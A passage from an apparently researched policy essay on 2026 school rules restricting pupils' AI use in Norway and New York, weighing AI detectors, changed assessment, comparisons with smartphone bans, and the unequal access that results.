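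Samuels promised to work with schools on clearer "detection mechanisms". Software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text is a poor basis for punishment, because even a modest rate of false alarms affects many honest pupils. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy. By the company's figures, it flagged 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written ones. If a chatbot wrote 20 of 100 essays, such a detector would flag about five of those 20 and about seven of the 80 that pupils wrote themselves. Newer detectors may be much better, but a pupil can still rewrite a chatbot's text until it passes.

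Norwegian schools have taken a more promising approach by changing the work they set. Nearly all the lower and upper secondary heads Marti and colleagues interviewed said AI had changed how they assess pupils. Their schools set fewer traditional written assignments at home, talk to pupils more about what they have learned, and hold more tests with little or no internet access. Several heads said their initial panic about cheating had eased. These changes make a chatbot less useful for getting a good grade, though pupils can still use one at home.

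Clearer rules might also help, though probably not with every pupil. Half of the pupils in a Danish survey by the children's charity Børns Vilkår had used a chatbot in a way they themselves called cheating, according to B.T.'s *Snyd med kunstig intelligens er udbredt i skolen viser undersøgelse* (2026) ("Cheating with AI is widespread in schools, survey shows"). Those pupils apparently knew they were doing something wrong, so another prohibition may not stop them. But many pupils were unsure when they may use AI, and several blamed the lack of common rules. A short, consistent rule is most likely to change the behaviour of pupils who are unsure.

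### The first three months

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have reported on whether Norwegian schools are following the recommendations. Interviews that Marti and colleagues published in June offer some clues about how heads might respond. One primary head said the school had not discussed an age limit and would not raise the matter unless someone else gave it guidance. Several of the schools that were waiting also said they lacked direction from their municipality. National advice, though not binding, could easily change what these schools do.

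Other head teachers will be harder to persuade. One at a primary school called it a great pity to limit pupils' access to AI, and wanted teachers who know the children to decide.

The survey of Norwegian heads runs twice a year, so the Directorate could repeat its 2025 questions about AI and compare the answers. It would learn more by asking how many pupils in each grade had used a generative tool in lessons during the past month. A school where only the teachers use AI, which the recommendations allow, would still answer yes to the old question.

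Gould's account of New York dates from 9 September, the day before most pupils returned, so it describes preparations rather than results. Some teachers had been trying out AI tools with their pupils and now had to stop. Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to comply, but it was unclear how the city would enforce the policy. The city controls its own devices and could count how often pupils try to open blocked tools on them. This would be an easy way to measure compliance at school, although it would miss everything pupils do on their own phones.

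### What happened with smartphones

Norway's 2024 national measure on phones was also a recommendation. The Directorate advised municipalities and schools to regulate phones and smartwatches strictly through their own rules of conduct, with different advice for each type of school. Ryssevik and colleagues found that by autumn 2025, 99% of heads in grades 1 to 10 and 93% in upper secondary schools said their school restricted phones.

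Schools' phone restrictions are only partly due to the recommendation. Three-quarters of the heads in grades 1 to 10 who answered a question about its effect said their school already had restrictions in line with it, and 18% said theirs had introduced them since. An earlier survey, in spring 2024, found that 96% of these schools restricted phones or smartwatches. The phone advice mostly matched what schools were already doing, but many would have to give up some of their current AI use to follow the AI advice.

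The evidence on enforcement is more encouraging for Norway. Only 15% of primary heads found the phone rules somewhat or very challenging to enforce, compared with 35% in lower secondary and 54% in upper secondary schools. Enforcement had also become easier since 2024. The AI recommendations are strictest for the youngest pupils, who seem most likely to follow such rules.

The best-known Norwegian evidence on the effects of phone bans is the economist Sara Abrahamsson's *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (2024). Abrahamsson asked lower secondary schools when they had restricted phones and linked their answers to data on bullying, grades and health care. Because schools acted in different years, she could compare pupils before and after a ban with pupils at schools whose rules had not changed at the time. This is better than comparing strict and lenient schools, which may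 differ in many other ways, but a school could have introduced other improvements along with its ban.

Bullying fell among both girls and boys after the bans. Girls' visits to specialists for psychological symptoms fell by about 60%, and their average grades rose slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations. Girls from poorer families benefited most. Abrahamsson found no similar improvement in boys' grades or mental health.

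The OECD reports that in PISA 2025, schools with phone bans or rules on devices tended to have less distraction in science lessons, but in most countries their pupils had similar or lower science scores. Schools with more disruption may be more likely to introduce bans, so this doesn't mean that bans lower scores.

Even if phone bans work as well as Abrahamsson found, an AI restriction may not. Phones distract their owners and the pupils nearby, and children can use them to bully each other during breaks. Collecting phones for the day deals with these problems directly. The main worry about chatbots is that pupils skip the practice they need, and much of that practice is homework, which they do after school, when they have their phones back. Chatbot use is also harder to spot than a phone, because a teacher can't tell from across the room whether a pupil's laptop is showing a dictionary or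 a chatbot.

In August, Nordtun asked schools to ban AI glasses because pupils should not have to wonder whether someone is filming them, Digi.no reported. AI glasses are a closer parallel to phones, since a teacher can ask a pupil to take them off. A successful ban on either would be weak evidence that rules can change how pupils use AI to write essays.

### Who gains and who loses

Buery's fear about misuse at home is partly about inequality, because some parents can show a child how to check a chatbot's answer and others have never used one. Nearly half of the American children in Common Sense Media's survey had never talked to their parents about AI safety, SSRS reports. Schools had not made up for this, since three-quarters of the children said their school had discussed what they may use AI for, but only just over half had learned how to use it safely.

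In PISA 2025, pupils from better-off families were more likely to say that school had taught them to judge the quality of AI-generated information. The OECD warns of a new divide in who learns to use AI critically. That divide existed before the 2026 policies, so lifting a restriction would not be enough to close it.

Open access could even widen the gaps in learning. Heads told Marti and colleagues that strong pupils often learn quickly to use AI effectively, while those who already struggle may not benefit in the same way. This is consistent with the trial in Sierra Leone, where the pupils who were already good at maths gained most. But the heads also saw AI as a help for pupils with dyslexia or ADHD and for those still learning Norwegian. A restriction without exceptions would be unfair to these children, which is a good reason for the exemptions in Norway and New York.

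Norway's plan may create a different inequality after seventh grade. Lower secondary pupils get access only once their teachers are competent, and large municipalities are likely to meet that condition first. In autumn 2025, 59% of municipalities with at least 20,000 inhabitants had a plan for AI in schools, compared with 31% of those with fewer than 5,000. A national rule for the youngest pupils spares small municipalities from writing their own, but a 14-year-old in a small town could still wait longer for access than one in Oslo.

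Croatia's voluntary courses reach only about one in eight primary schools, and within those schools only the pupils who sign up. CARNET allows schools to use its material during ordinary school hours, so a school could reach the other pupils by teaching a few of its lessons on checking answers and protecting personal data.
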